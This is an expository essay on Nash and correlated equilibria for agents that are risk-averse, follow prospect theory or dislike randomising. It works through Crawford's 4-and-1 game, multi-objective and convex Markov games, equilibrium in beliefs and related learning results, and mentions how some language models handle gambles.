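In a game, an opponent's mixed strategy turns each of an agent's actions into a lottery, so the way an agent chooses among gambles is relevant to how it plays. If the agent maximises expected utility, those choices provide the utilities for the payoff table. For example, if an agent is indifferent between 7.57 points and an even chance of 20 points or nothing, then 7.57 points has a utility of 0.5 on a scale where nothing is 0 and 20 points is 1. But the table holds only for the conditions of the experiment. Kimi K3 would need one table when it plays for itself and another when it plays for a person, and most of the models would need new tables as the stakes rise. Training a model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion might make its utilities more predictable.

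The experiments provide much less evidence on whether an agent will randomise when equilibrium requires it. None of them offered a model a coin toss between two options that it valued equally, which would show whether it likes, dislikes or does not care about mixing. Their results on ties suggest that models follow fixed habits rather than randomise. Most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested strongly favoured one of two identical portfolios, and most of those that Marks and Vollberg tested chose a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. An opponent who knows of such a habit can use it to predict the agent's moves and win games like matching pennies.

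An agent also has to estimate its opponent's probabilities from past play or by reasoning about the opponent, so the gap that Ge and colleagues found between stated odds and histories of outcomes could affect how conversational models play. Unknown odds may affect reasoning models too. In experiments by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B usually preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance to one with unknown odds. That could be an aversion to unknown probabilities, as in the smooth model, or a pessimistic guess about them. In a game, either could lead the model away from actions whose payoff depends heavily on the opponent.

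Calculating an average is easy when the prompt supplies every number. In a game against another player, the agent must first predict what that player will do, and that player may be trying to predict the agent too. An agent can therefore handle every gamble perfectly and still mispredict the other player.

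## When does a Nash equilibrium cease to exist?

In some games, such as matching pennies, every equilibrium requires the players to choose at random. Expected-utility maximisers are always willing to randomise between equally good actions, but an agent that dislikes randomising usually refuses. If a game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, one such agent can therefore leave it with no Nash equilibrium, even if all the other players maximise expected utility.

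A Nash equilibrium can cease to exist when agents that dislike randomising play games that reward unpredictability, such as inspections, security patrols and bluffing. Two drivers who need to pick the same side of the road have no reason to randomise, so they still have an equilibrium even if they dislike it.

An agent may dislike mixing because of how it values lotteries, or because it applies a non-linear utility function to its average results.

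### Crawford's argument

Preferences are quasiconvex if a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two. They are strictly quasiconvex if a mixture of two different lotteries is always worse than the better one. If an agent with strictly quasiconvex preferences is indifferent between two different lotteries, it prefers either of them to a coin toss between them and would pay a small fee to avoid the toss.

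Crawford considers a game in which the column player pays the row player an amount a if both choose their first action, b if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Both amounts are positive, and they differ. Each player likes any shift of probability towards having more money, and at least one has strictly quasiconvex preferences. The argument has four steps:

1. If one player's action is certain, the other has a single best reply, which is pure. For example, if the column player is sure to choose the first action, the row player gets a for certain by doing the same, and any mixture would put some probability on getting nothing.
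2. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. Where the row player wins something, the column player would switch, and where the row player wins nothing, the row player would switch.
3. Both players must therefore randomise in any equilibrium.
4. A player with strictly quasiconvex preferences never randomises between actions that lead to different lotteries, and here the two actions always do. The game has no Nash equilibrium.

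### A game with stakes of 4 and 1

Suppose that a is $4 and b is $1, and that the column player maximises expected money. The row player values a lottery at

3 × P(4)² + (P(4) + P(1))²

where P(4) and P(1) are the chances of winning $4 and $1. This is rank-dependent utility with utility equal to money and the weighting function w(p) = p². A sure $4 is worth 4 and a sure $1 is worth 1, but a 50% chance of $4 is worth only 1.

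Let q be the probability that the column player chooses their first action. The row player's first action wins $4 with probability q, which is worth 4q². The second action wins $1 with probability 1 − q, which is worth (1 − q)². The two are equal when q = 1/3, where each is worth 4/9. An even mixture wins $4 with probability 1/6 and $1 with probability 1/3, so it is worth 3 × 1/36 + 1/4 = 1/3, less than either action alone.

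The row player refuses to mix at every other value of q as well. Since P(4) = pq and P(1) = (1 − p)(1 − q), the value of a mixed strategy is

3p²q² + (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))²

For a fixed q, this is a parabola in p. The coefficient of p² is 3q² + (2q − 1)², which is always positive, so the parabola opens upwards and its highest point between p = 0 and p = 1 is at one of the ends. The row player's best reply is the first action if q is above 1/3 and the second if q is below 1/3. If q is exactly 1/3, both pure actions are best replies, but no mixture of them is.

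Best replies then form a cycle. If the row player chooses the first action, the column player chooses the second and pays nothing. The row player then switches to the second action to win $1. The column player switches to the first action to avoid paying, and the row player switches back to the first action to win $4, which restarts the cycle.

If the row player also maximised expected money, the game would have an equilibrium in which each player chooses the first action one time in five. The column player would still be willing to randomise if the row player chose the first action one time in five, because either action would cost it $0.80 on average, so the equilibrium fails only because the row player will not randomise.

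### How abruptly existence fails

Even a slight dislike of mixing can remove the equilibrium. Suppose the row player instead values a lottery at its mean minus c times its variance, where c is a small positive number. Mixing two actions with different means adds variance, so the row player would mix only if the means are equal, which happens at q = 1/5. But the first action then has a variance of 2.56 and the second only 0.16, so the row player strictly prefers the second, and the game has no equilibrium for any positive c, although it has one when c is zero.

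A small c has less dramatic consequences, because the row player would lose very little by mixing. If both players choose the first action with probability 1/5, the column player has no reason to change, and the row player could gain only 0.48c by always choosing the second action, or about half a cent when c = 0.01. Agents that ignore gains of that size could still behave almost as the classical equilibrium predicts. The row player dislikes mixing more in the rank-dependent example. When q = 1/3, choosing the first action with probability 1/5 would lose the row player about 16% of the lottery's value.

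An equilibrium can exist even when players strongly dislike mixing, if the stakes are exactly equal. If a = b and both players choose each action half the time, the row player wins with probability ½, and neither player can change that lottery alone. Neither therefore gains by choosing an action outright instead of mixing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a two-player game of pure conflict has an equilibrium of this kind only if each payoff appears equally often in every row and every column of the table. Ordinary matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors meet this condition, but Crawford concludes that such games are extremely rare.

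### Do agents dislike mixing?

The Allais choices show that many people violate independence, but they do not show whether these people like or dislike mixing. Asking people to rank two lotteries and a random mixture of the two tests this more directly. In an experiment by Coombs and Huang that Crawford describes, 45% of the observations were inconsistent with linearity in the probabilities. Of these, 59% fitted a liking for mixing and 41% a dislike. About 18% of all the observations therefore fitted a dislike for mixing, the preference under which a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Three later experiments also found violations split roughly equally between the two.

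An agent that maximises expected utility can also appear to dislike mixing if it has to prepare before it learns the outcome. Suppose goods will arrive at either a northern or a southern depot, and the agent must send its only truck in advance. Meeting the goods is worth 10 and missing them is worth nothing. If the agent knows which depot the goods will reach, it gets 10. If a coin toss decides, it can expect only 5. An observer who doesn't know about the truck will see an agent that strictly prefers either certainty to a mixture. Kreps and Porteus showed that hidden decisions of this sort always produce quasiconvex preferences. If the agent can toss the coin before it sends the truck, it gets 10 however the coin lands, so mixing no longer leaves it worse off.

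Pressure from exploitation does not necessarily make a Nash equilibrium more likely to exist. The economist Jerry Green studied whether a trader could lead an agent through a series of gambles that leaves it with worse prospects than if it had refused them all. He found that quasiconvex preferences protect an agent from this, but agents without them are generally vulnerable. Such pressure would therefore tend to remove a liking for mixing but not a dislike of it. Green's argument assumes that the agent reconsiders its plan along the way, so it does not apply to an agent that sticks to its plans.

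The gambling experiments with language models left this question open.

### Utility applied to average results

Many agents have several objectives, such as speed and energy use, so their payoff is a list of numbers. A utility function combines the list into a single number. An agent can apply the function to the result of each round and then average the utilities. This is ordinary expected utility, which researchers call expected scalarised returns. The agent can instead average the results first and apply the function to the averages, which they call scalarised expected returns. The warehouse agent that cared about its average stocks used this second method.

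*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who wants to travel both quickly and comfortably. If the commuter cares about each trip, the right calculation is to work out the utility of each trip and then take the average. If the commuter cares about the overall pattern, it is to average speed and comfort across trips first and then work out the utility of those averages. The two calculations always agree if the utility function is linear.

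Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, showed that agents that use average results may have no equilibrium. In their "(Im)balancing act" game, two players each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same pair of payoffs:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
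| Middle | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Right | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Player 1's utility is the sum of the squares of the two payoffs, which is highest when they are unequal. Player 2's utility is the product of the two payoffs, which is highest when they are equal.

To see why there is no equilibrium, count left as +1, middle as 0 and right as −1, and let s and t be the averages of player 1's and player 2's choices. The average payoffs are then 2 + s + t and 2 − s − t, so player 1's utility is 8 + 2(s + t)² and player 2's is 4 − (s + t)².

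Player 2 wants s + t to be zero and can always do this by setting t = −s. Player 1 wants s + t to be as far from zero as possible, so player 1 always plays left or always plays right, whichever side player 2 leans towards. If player 1 always plays left, player 2 always plays right, player 1 then moves to the right as well, player 2 moves to the left, and so on. Player 2 can't end this cycle by always playing middle, because player 1 would then always play one side, and player 2 would want to move to the other.

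If both players apply their utility functions to each outcome instead, the game has an equilibrium. Player 2 always plays middle, and player 1 plays left and right each half the time. Every round ends with payoffs of (3, 1) or (1, 3), which gives player 1 a utility of 10 and player 2 a utility of 3. If the players apply their utility functions to average payoffs, the same strategies produce (2, 2), which is worth only 8 to player 1, who could get 10 by always playing left.

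Rădulescu and colleagues also had simple learning agents play the game under scalarised expected returns, in 100 runs of 10,000 episodes. Each agent estimated the average payoffs of its own actions and then calculated the mixed strategy with the highest utility. It explored at random 10% of the time at first and less often later. Even when exploration had almost stopped, the agents kept cycling among a few combinations of actions, mostly both playing middle or one playing left and the other right. They also failed to settle in a version without the middle action. In a different game with three pure equilibria, the same method ended at one of them about 95% of the time, so it can find an equilibrium in at least some games.

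Such cycles alone would be weak evidence that no equilibrium exists, because simple learners often circle a mixed equilibrium without reaching it. Here the proof rules out an equilibrium, so even a better learning method could not have found one.

### Tossing the coin only once

In these games, a player's utility can depend on whether it tosses a coin once or before every round. Röpke, Groenland and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games*, consider a player with player 1's utility function who can get (3, 1) from one action and (1, 3) from the other. Tossing a coin before every round gives average payoffs of (2, 2) and a utility of 8. Tossing it once and repeating the chosen action gives a utility of 10, whichever way the coin lands.

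An equilibrium provably always exists if players may randomise once among whole strategies and their utility functions are continuous. In the (Im)balancing act, one equilibrium has player 1 toss a coin to decide between always playing left and always playing right, while player 2 always plays middle. Player 2 doesn't know which side player 1 has picked, so favouring either side would lose on average.

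This works only if player 2 cannot react. After a few rounds of left, player 2 would work out the result of the toss and start playing right. Röpke and colleagues suggest auctions in which each bidder must give an automated auctioneer a strategy in advance, and the auctioneer then runs many rounds without further instructions. The original problem remains for agents that can watch each other and adapt.

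### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

A finite game always has an equilibrium when its players maximise expected utility. If the players take variance into account, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does can be intractable.

Fiat and Papadimitriou introduced the problem of computing equilibria for players with risk-averse valuations. They also sketched a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium when players care about both the mean and the variance. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. But their proof sketch had gaps and errors, which Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledged, according to *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2018).

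Mavronicolas and Monien gave a full proof. Their players minimise a cost, and score each strategy by its expected cost plus a penalty for risk. They showed that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard in two settings, even when all the numbers in the game are small:

- Two players with many actions each, when the penalty is any positive multiple of the variance or of the standard deviation.
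- Many players with two actions each, when the penalty is the variance, the standard deviation or certain combinations of higher even moments. Here the problem is hard even for simple scheduling games, in which each player picks one of two links and pays for the others who pick the same one.

The two-player proof uses a version of Crawford's game as a building block, because it has no equilibrium under these valuations.

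If players refused to mix under all circumstances, a two-player game would be easy to check, since one could go through the table cell by cell. Players that penalise variance will sometimes mix, however. If an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, the variance of its cost is

λ × (variance of the first) + (1 − λ) × (variance of the second) + λ(1 − λ) × (difference in means)²

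The last term is the extra risk from mixing, and it is zero when the two actions have the same mean. Such an agent is therefore willing to mix only if its opponents equalise both the means and the variances of its actions, whereas an expected-cost minimiser needs only equal means.

Mavronicolas and Monien note that, by a result of Brautbar and colleagues, when players minimise expected cost plus variance, games with a mixed equilibrium make up a vanishing share of all games. The hardness result therefore concerns specially constructed games. In a game with randomly drawn payoffs, checking the pure strategies will almost certainly show whether an equilibrium exists.

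Mavronicolas and Monien also consider risk-averse players that apply an increasing convex function to each cost, take the average and then apply the inverse of the function. Games between these players always have an equilibrium, because the players rank lotteries exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

### Objectives that guarantee an equilibrium

An equilibrium is still guaranteed under Debreu's weaker condition, that each player's objective is continuous and is quasiconcave in the player's own mixture. Röpke and colleagues (2022) applied this condition to players that use average results and proved that an equilibrium exists if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcavity roughly means that the player prefers a balance among its objectives to an extreme result on one. An equilibrium is not guaranteed if the utility functions are strictly convex.

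A preference for mixing can change which strategies are in equilibrium. In one example, an athlete shares a small gym with a resident who always wants to run. Running gives the athlete payoffs of 4 for cardiovascular health and 1 for strength, while lifting weights gives 1 and 4. The athlete values a strategy by multiplying its average payoffs for health and strength. Always running or always lifting is worth 4, but doing each half the time is worth 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. In equilibrium, the athlete mixes evenly and strictly prefers to do so.

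Rejection sampling, one method for training language models, has an objective that meets this condition because it is concave. GRPO's objective fails the condition when success rates are high, because it then disfavours mixing, so agents that pursued it in a game would not be guaranteed an equilibrium.

### Convex Markov games

Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, extended the guarantee to games played over many steps. In a Markov game, the agents' joint actions determine their rewards and the next state, and each agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent's total reward depends on how often it takes each action in each state. With later steps discounted by a factor γ below 1, this frequency is

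μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

where Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The full list of these frequencies is called the agent's occupancy measure.

In an ordinary Markov game, an agent's utility is the sum of the frequencies weighted by the rewards. Some goals do not fit this form, such as exploring all states evenly, copying the overall pattern of an expert's behaviour, or not spending too long in dangerous places. A convex Markov game allows any continuous utility that is concave in the agent's own frequencies. It is called convex because the agent's loss, which is the negative of its utility, is convex.

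Concavity means that averaging two patterns of behaviour gives the agent at least the average of their utilities. This excludes some cautious agents, such as one whose utility subtracts a multiple of the variance of its reward at each step. Variance is the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward, so subtracting it adds a multiple of the square of the average reward, which is convex.

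Gemp and colleagues proved that every convex Markov game has an equilibrium in which each agent follows a single policy. They call this a pure equilibrium, although the policies may choose actions at random. A standard theorem easily implies that there is also an equilibrium in which agents randomise among whole policies, but a probability distribution over policies is much harder to learn than one policy.

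The usual existence proof fails because the set of best replies need not be convex. Suppose that on each trip a robot enters a side room with probability g and, once inside, inspects a shelf with probability h. Its goal is to inspect the shelf on exactly half of its trips, so every policy with g × h = ½ is a best reply. The robot can enter on every trip and inspect the shelf half the time, or enter on half of its trips and inspect the shelf whenever it is inside. Averaging these two policies gives g = h = ¾, and the robot then inspects the shelf on about 56% of its trips, so the average is not a best reply.

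Proofs for ordinary Markov games avoid this difficulty with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent can therefore find its best actions in each state separately, and these do form a convex set. The robot cannot do this, because whether it should inspect the shelf now depends on how often it inspects it overall.

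Gemp and colleagues therefore used a more general theorem of Debreu's. It requires only that the set of best replies be contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving the set. The robot's best policies form a curved line in the space of g and h. The line is not convex, but one can shrink it to a point along its own length.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a simpler proof that a Nash equilibrium exists, for a wider class of games in which an agent's utility may also depend on how often the other agents visit each state. For example, a team of patrol robots may be rewarded for how closely its combined visits match a target. The proof requires each agent's utility to be jointly concave in all the agents' visit frequencies.

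The proof uses a property called gradient domination. If every state has some chance of being visited and no small change to an agent's policy would improve its utility to first order, then no large change would improve it either. An equilibrium is therefore any combination of policies that stays the same when each agent adjusts its own policy in the direction of steepest improvement. This adjustment is a continuous function from policies to policies, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and the proof does not need to examine sets of best replies.

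Barakat and colleagues also state that there is a set of policies that is an equilibrium from every starting state, but this cannot hold for all such utilities. Suppose that chance takes the robot into the side room on half of its trips, and its target is to inspect the shelf on half of its trips. If it starts at the junction, it must inspect the shelf on every visit to the room, but if it starts in the room, it should inspect only on every second visit. No single policy does both, so their result must need further conditions.

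Agents may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. The method of Gemp and colleagues requires full knowledge of how the game moves from state to state and is not guaranteed to converge, although it worked well in their experiments. Barakat and colleagues designed a method that learns from sampled play instead. They proved that it approaches an equilibrium in potential games, where a single function tracks what every agent gains by changing its policy, as when all agents share one goal. The sampled play needed grows roughly with the fifth power of the desired accuracy, so halving the error takes about 32 times as much. The method has no such guarantee outside potential games.

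## Which equilibria survive when agents will not randomise?

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player is as uncertain about its own next action as its opponents are. An agent that dislikes randomising will not accept this uncertainty, so the game with stakes of $4 and $1 has no Nash equilibrium. But an agent can know what it will do while its opponent remains unsure, and Crawford used this difference to define an equilibrium that exists in every finite game with continuous preferences. A mediator can also create the unpredictability by making private recommendations, but only if the agents evaluate each recommendation separately instead of all together.

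### Equilibrium in beliefs

For two players, an equilibrium in beliefs consists of two probability distributions. P is the column player's belief about the row player's action, and Q is the row player's belief about the column player's action. Each player knows both distributions. Each distribution must be an average of strategies that are best replies to the other.

A Nash equilibrium requires more, because P itself must be a best reply to Q, and Q to P. The difference disappears when both players have quasiconcave preferences, as all expected-utility maximisers do, because an average of best replies is then also a best reply.

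Crawford proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players' preferences are continuous. The proof replaces each player with an imaginary one that doesn't mind mixing. If a player dislikes mixing, the set of its mixed strategies worth at least a given amount can have gaps. In the 4-and-1 game, when the column player's first action has a probability of 1/3, only the row player's two pure actions are worth at least 4/9. The imaginary player's set also includes every mixture of the strategies in the original player's set, which fills the gaps.

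The imaginary players have continuous and quasiconcave preferences, so they have a Nash equilibrium by Debreu's theorem. Each imaginary player's best replies are mixtures of the corresponding real player's best replies, so this Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium in beliefs for the real players.

### Solving the game with stakes of 4 and 1

Let p and q be the believed probabilities that the row player and the column player choose their first actions. In equilibrium, neither player can be certain of the other's action, because the best replies would then form the cycle described earlier. A player can be unsure only if both of the other player's actions are best replies.

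The column player expects to pay 4p with its first action and 1 − p with its second, and these are equal at p = 1/5. The row player, whose weighting function is w(p) = p², finds its two actions equally good at q = 1/3, as before. The beliefs about the row player are therefore (1/5, 4/5), and those about the column player are (1/3, 2/3). If the row player maximised expected money, the beliefs about the column player would instead be (1/5, 4/5).

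The row player's unusual preferences thus change what it must believe about its opponent, but not what its opponent believes about it. Because it gives little weight to small chances, it will try for the $4 only if the column player seems more likely to choose the first action than an expected-utility maximiser would require. The column player expects to pay $0.80 against either kind of row player, but this one values its position at only 4/9, or about 44 cents for sure.

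Equilibrium in beliefs also survives when the row player instead subtracts a small multiple c of the variance from the mean, a change that makes Nash equilibrium suddenly fail. With c = 0.01, q rises only from 20% to about 20.5%.

Crawford found that equilibrium beliefs respond to changes in a game in similar ways whether players dislike mixing or maximise expected utility, because in both cases the beliefs have to make pure actions equally good. If players like mixing, the beliefs can respond in qualitatively different ways.

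### What the beliefs describe

The beliefs can describe uncertainty about a choice a player has already made. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Crawford quotes, used matching pennies as an example. Each player knows what it will do, thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and knows the other thinks the same about it.

The probabilities in a mixed strategy can also describe frequencies in a population. Suppose the column player meets a row player drawn at random from a large group. One-fifth of the group always choose the first action, and the rest always choose the second. The column player should then assign the two actions probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5, although no row player ever randomises. Both actions are equally good for the row players, so none of them has a reason to change.

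This second interpretation needs some variety in the population. If all the row players are copies of one AI model that break ties in the same way, they will all choose the same action, and each action's frequency will be zero or one. Differences in their prompts or past experience might provide the variety, but nothing ensures the right proportions.

For the beliefs to be shared, the players need to know a good deal about each other. Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed that, in a two-player game between expected-utility maximisers, it is enough for each player to know the other's payoffs and beliefs and to know that the other is rational. The column player can then work out the row player's best replies and will give no probability to any other action. The row player reasons about the column player in the same way, so the beliefs form an equilibrium.

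In this argument, being rational means only choosing a best reply. Oscar Volij's *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) generalises the result to a large class of preferences outside expected utility. With three or more players the conditions are stricter, because two players might disagree about a third. Aumann and Brandenburger's result then also requires that the players start from the same probabilities and that their beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on (Lo, *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty*, 1995).

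Strangers rarely know each other's beliefs. A public record of how similar agents have played could help if the agents interpret it the same way.

### Does the concept predict actions?

Equilibrium in beliefs predicts little about a single play of the 4-and-1 game. Both actions are best replies for both players, so any of the four outcomes is consistent with the equilibrium. Crawford accepts that the theory doesn't determine which best reply a player chooses. Nash equilibrium has a milder form of the same problem, since a player that randomises has no positive reason to use the equilibrium probabilities.

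The concept gives stronger predictions for many plays than for one. If 1,000 pairs from a large population each play once, and beliefs match frequencies, about 333 of the column players should choose the first action, compared with 200 if the row players maximised expected money. Researchers could also ask players for their beliefs or infer them from side bets. Even for a single play, the concept rules out any action that is not a best reply to the equilibrium beliefs.

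Repeated play between the same two agents is harder to explain. If the row player always chooses the same action, the column player will soon notice, and the cycle of best replies will start again. The row player can avoid this by following a secret list of actions that someone else drew up at random, with the first action in one-fifth of the places. It then knows its next action, but the column player can only guess. Since both actions are worth the same to the row player in each round, it has no reason to depart from the list. This works only if the row player values each round separately. If it cares about its overall distribution of winnings, following the list is as bad for it as tossing the coin.

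### Recommendations one at a time or all together

A mediator can draw up such a list for both players. In the 4-and-1 game, suppose that the mediator draws a pair of actions with the following probabilities and privately tells each player its own part:

| Row player \ Column player | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/15 | 2/15 |
| Second | 4/15 | 8/15 |

Whichever action the mediator recommends, the row player concludes that the column player will choose the first action with probability 1/3. Both of the row player's actions are then worth 4/9, so it is willing to obey. The column player is also willing to obey, because it always concludes that the row player will choose the first action with probability 1/5. No other distribution is a correlated equilibrium of this game when players evaluate each recommendation separately.

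The result changes if the row player evaluates the mediator's whole plan before hearing a recommendation. Obeying then means accepting a random mixture of the two actions, which is worth about 0.37. The row player would rather ignore the mediator and always choose the same action, which is worth 4/9, or about 0.44.

Rădulescu and colleagues define two kinds of correlated equilibrium for agents that apply their utility functions to average results. In a single-signal equilibrium, an agent receives one recommendation that stays the same over many rounds and calculates its average results given that recommendation. In a multi-signal equilibrium, the recommendation can change every round, and the agent averages its results over all the recommendations before applying its utility function. The single-signal version would suit an electricity network in which a price holds for an hour or more while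 households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance.

In the (Im)balancing act, player 1 wants the two average payoffs to be unequal and player 2 wants them to be equal. The game has a single-signal equilibrium in which the mediator always recommends middle to player 2 and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to recommend left or right to player 1.

If player 1 hears "left" and obeys, its average payoffs are (3, 1), with a utility of 10. Playing right would give (1, 3) and the same utility, while playing middle or any mixture would give less. Player 2 knows that player 1 is equally likely to play left or right, so it expects average payoffs of (2, 2). These give it a utility of 4, the most it can get. Both players therefore obey.

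Rădulescu and colleagues' example is less robust. The mediator recommends left to player 1 with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. Player 2 then gets a utility of 3.75 from middle and cannot do better by switching to left or right. But it can get 4 by tossing a coin between middle and right, so the example is an equilibrium only if players cannot randomise when they disobey the mediator.

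No multi-signal equilibrium exists in this game. When player 1 averages over both recommendations, the fair coin gives it only 8, so it would rather always play left. More generally, player 1 obeys only if the mediator always sends it to the same side, because any switching between sides brings its average payoffs closer together. Player 2 must also not favour the opposite side. But once player 2 knows which side player 1 will play, it wants to play the opposite side every time, so one of the two always disobeys.

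For an expected-utility maximiser, obeying is best after every recommendation exactly when it is best on average over all of them. This may not hold for other agents, so the designer of a coordination system has to know over what period they evaluate their results.

### Learning under cumulative prospect theory

Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium by learning, without a mediator, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed for expected-utility maximisers. In every round, each player forecasts what the others will do and chooses a best reply. The forecasts must be calibrated, which means that over the rounds in which a player forecasts a 70% chance of some action, that action must occur about 70% of the time. If all players' forecasts are calibrated, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

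Phade and Anantharam (2018) asked in *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences* whether this still holds for players that follow cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory. Kerim Keskin had already defined a correlated equilibrium for such players and shown that every finite game has one. In Keskin's equilibrium, as in a single-signal equilibrium, each player evaluates its actions after hearing its recommendation. But Phade and Anantharam found that calibrated learning can lead players away from these equilibria.

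In their example, player 2 has four actions and is indifferent among them. Player 1 has two actions, with these payoffs:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 4.60 | 3.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Player 1 values money linearly but weights a 50% chance of a gain at only about 0.435. Player 2 cycles through I, II, III and IV. In odd rounds, player 1 forecasts that I and III are equally likely, and in even rounds that II and IV are equally likely. These forecasts are calibrated, because each action occurs in half of the rounds in which player 1 gives it a 50% chance.

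Under either forecast, action 0 is worth 2.00, slightly more than the 1.99 from action 1, so player 1 always plays action 0. Over many rounds, player 1 plays action 0 against each of player 2's four actions equally often. But if player 1 thought all four were equally likely, action 0 would be worth only about 1.985, and player 1 would choose action 1. The long-run record of play is therefore not a correlated equilibrium in Keskin's sense. Phade and Anantharam add a third player so that the cycling itself results from calibrated forecasts and best replies.

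The example depends on the shape of the set of forecasts for which action 0 is best. Under expected utility, an action that is best for two forecasts is also best for any average of them, but this may not hold under cumulative prospect theory.

Phade and Anantharam then allow the mediator to send any private message, not only the name of an action. In the example, the mediator can tell player 1 "odd" or "even". Player 1 plays action 0 after either message, which reproduces the long-run record. Phade and Anantharam call the results of such schemes mediated correlated equilibria and prove that calibrated learning always approaches the set of these equilibria.

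The extra messages make no difference for expected-utility maximisers. By the revelation principle, a mediator who can achieve a result with any system of messages can also achieve it by only recommending actions. This principle fails under cumulative prospect theory, because replacing both "odd" and "even" with "play 0" hides information that keeps player 1 willing to play action 0. The failure does not appear in games with two players and two actions each, where the equilibria are the same with or without the extra messages.

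Learning methods based on regret can also fail when players do not maximise expected utility. A player has no regret if, for each action, it would not have preferred a different one in the rounds where it chose that action. Some learning methods guarantee this in the long run for expected-utility maximisers, whatever their opponents do. Phade and Anantharam give a game in which no learning method can guarantee it for a player with prospect-theory preferences.

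Each of player 1's choices in the example was best given a forecast that turned out to be accurate, but an observer who sees only the frequencies would conclude that player 1 is making a mistake. To predict such an agent's behaviour, an observer needs to know which situations the agent treats as different.

### Simulations of mixed populations

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated games between agents with prospect-theory preferences, which stood in for people, and agents that learned to maximise their average reward, which stood in for AI. No actual people took part. The simulations had three types of agent:

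- A reward learner, which estimates the value of each action from experience and usually picks the best one.
- A prospect-theory learner, which also estimates rewards from experience but applies cumulative prospect theory to them, with the standard estimates for people, when it chooses.
- An informed prospect-theory agent, which knows all the payoffs and doesn't learn. It assumes that its opponent will make a best reply to whatever it does.

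All pairings of these types played seven games with two actions per player, in runs of 50,000 steps. In some versions the learners remembered the last two rounds, and in others they had no memory. Waldner and colleagues also varied the reference point that separates gains from losses, basing it on the agent's own past payoffs, its opponent's payoffs or the agent's estimates of what its actions were worth.

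In the prisoner's dilemma, almost all pairs ended up defecting, as ordinary theory predicts. In the stag hunt, where cooperation yields the best outcome but is risky, most pairs learned to cooperate. The exceptions included pairs of reward learners without memory, which settled on the safe but worse outcome.

In matching pennies with memory, some prospect-theory learners chose one action about nine times as often as the other, far from the equal split in equilibrium. This rarely lowered their payoffs. Neither kind of learner had a clear overall advantage.

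Two informed agents did badly in games where one of them had to give way. In chicken, both refused to swerve and lost 10 points in every round. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places, each insisted on its favourite and both got nothing.

These failures are not evidence about prospect theory. An informed agent is certain of how its opponent will respond, so it treats each action as having a sure payoff, and its value function does not change how sure payoffs rank. Apart from near-ties, an agent that maximised expected reward with the same belief about its opponent would make the same choices.

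Two of the games were meant to show what happens when prospect-theory players have no Nash equilibrium. In one, which the economist Jack Ochs studied, the row player can win 4 or 1, as in Crawford's game. In its ordinary equilibrium, the row player chooses its first action half the time and the column player chooses its own first action 20% of the time. Philip Leclerc had earlier found that the corresponding probabilities in the equilibrium in beliefs for prospect-theory players are about 50% and 5%.

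Without memory, some pairs ended near 50% and 10%, and others near an even split for both players. None settled at the predicted point. In this game, prospect theory changed nearly half of the learner's choices with two of the three kinds of reference point, compared with at most about 10% in the other games.

The other game was a version of Crawford's. All the pairs, including pairs of reward learners, settled on pure strategies, and Waldner and colleagues took this as support for Crawford's argument. But in their printed payoff table, each player has one action that is better whatever the other does. Ordinary theory therefore also predicts pure strategies, so the result does not test Crawford's argument.

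The simulations show that prospect-theory preferences can change how agents learn to play, but they do not reliably show how such agents end up playing. A clearer test would use a game like the one with stakes of 4 and 1 and compare two learners with the same information and learning rule but different preferences.

### Learning methods with guarantees

For some games with prospect-theory players, researchers can prove that a learning method works. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies games in which each agent's payoff is a share of a common benefit plus an individual reward that the agent evaluates by prospect theory. One example is a group of robots that try to meet at one place while each uses energy.

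These are potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's gains. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues add a small term to this function so that it has a single peak, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Their method repeatedly replaces the function with a simpler one that lies below it and touches it at the current strategies, then moves to the simpler function's peak. The method converges exponentially fast, even when the payoffs have kinks, as prospect-theory values do at the reference point.

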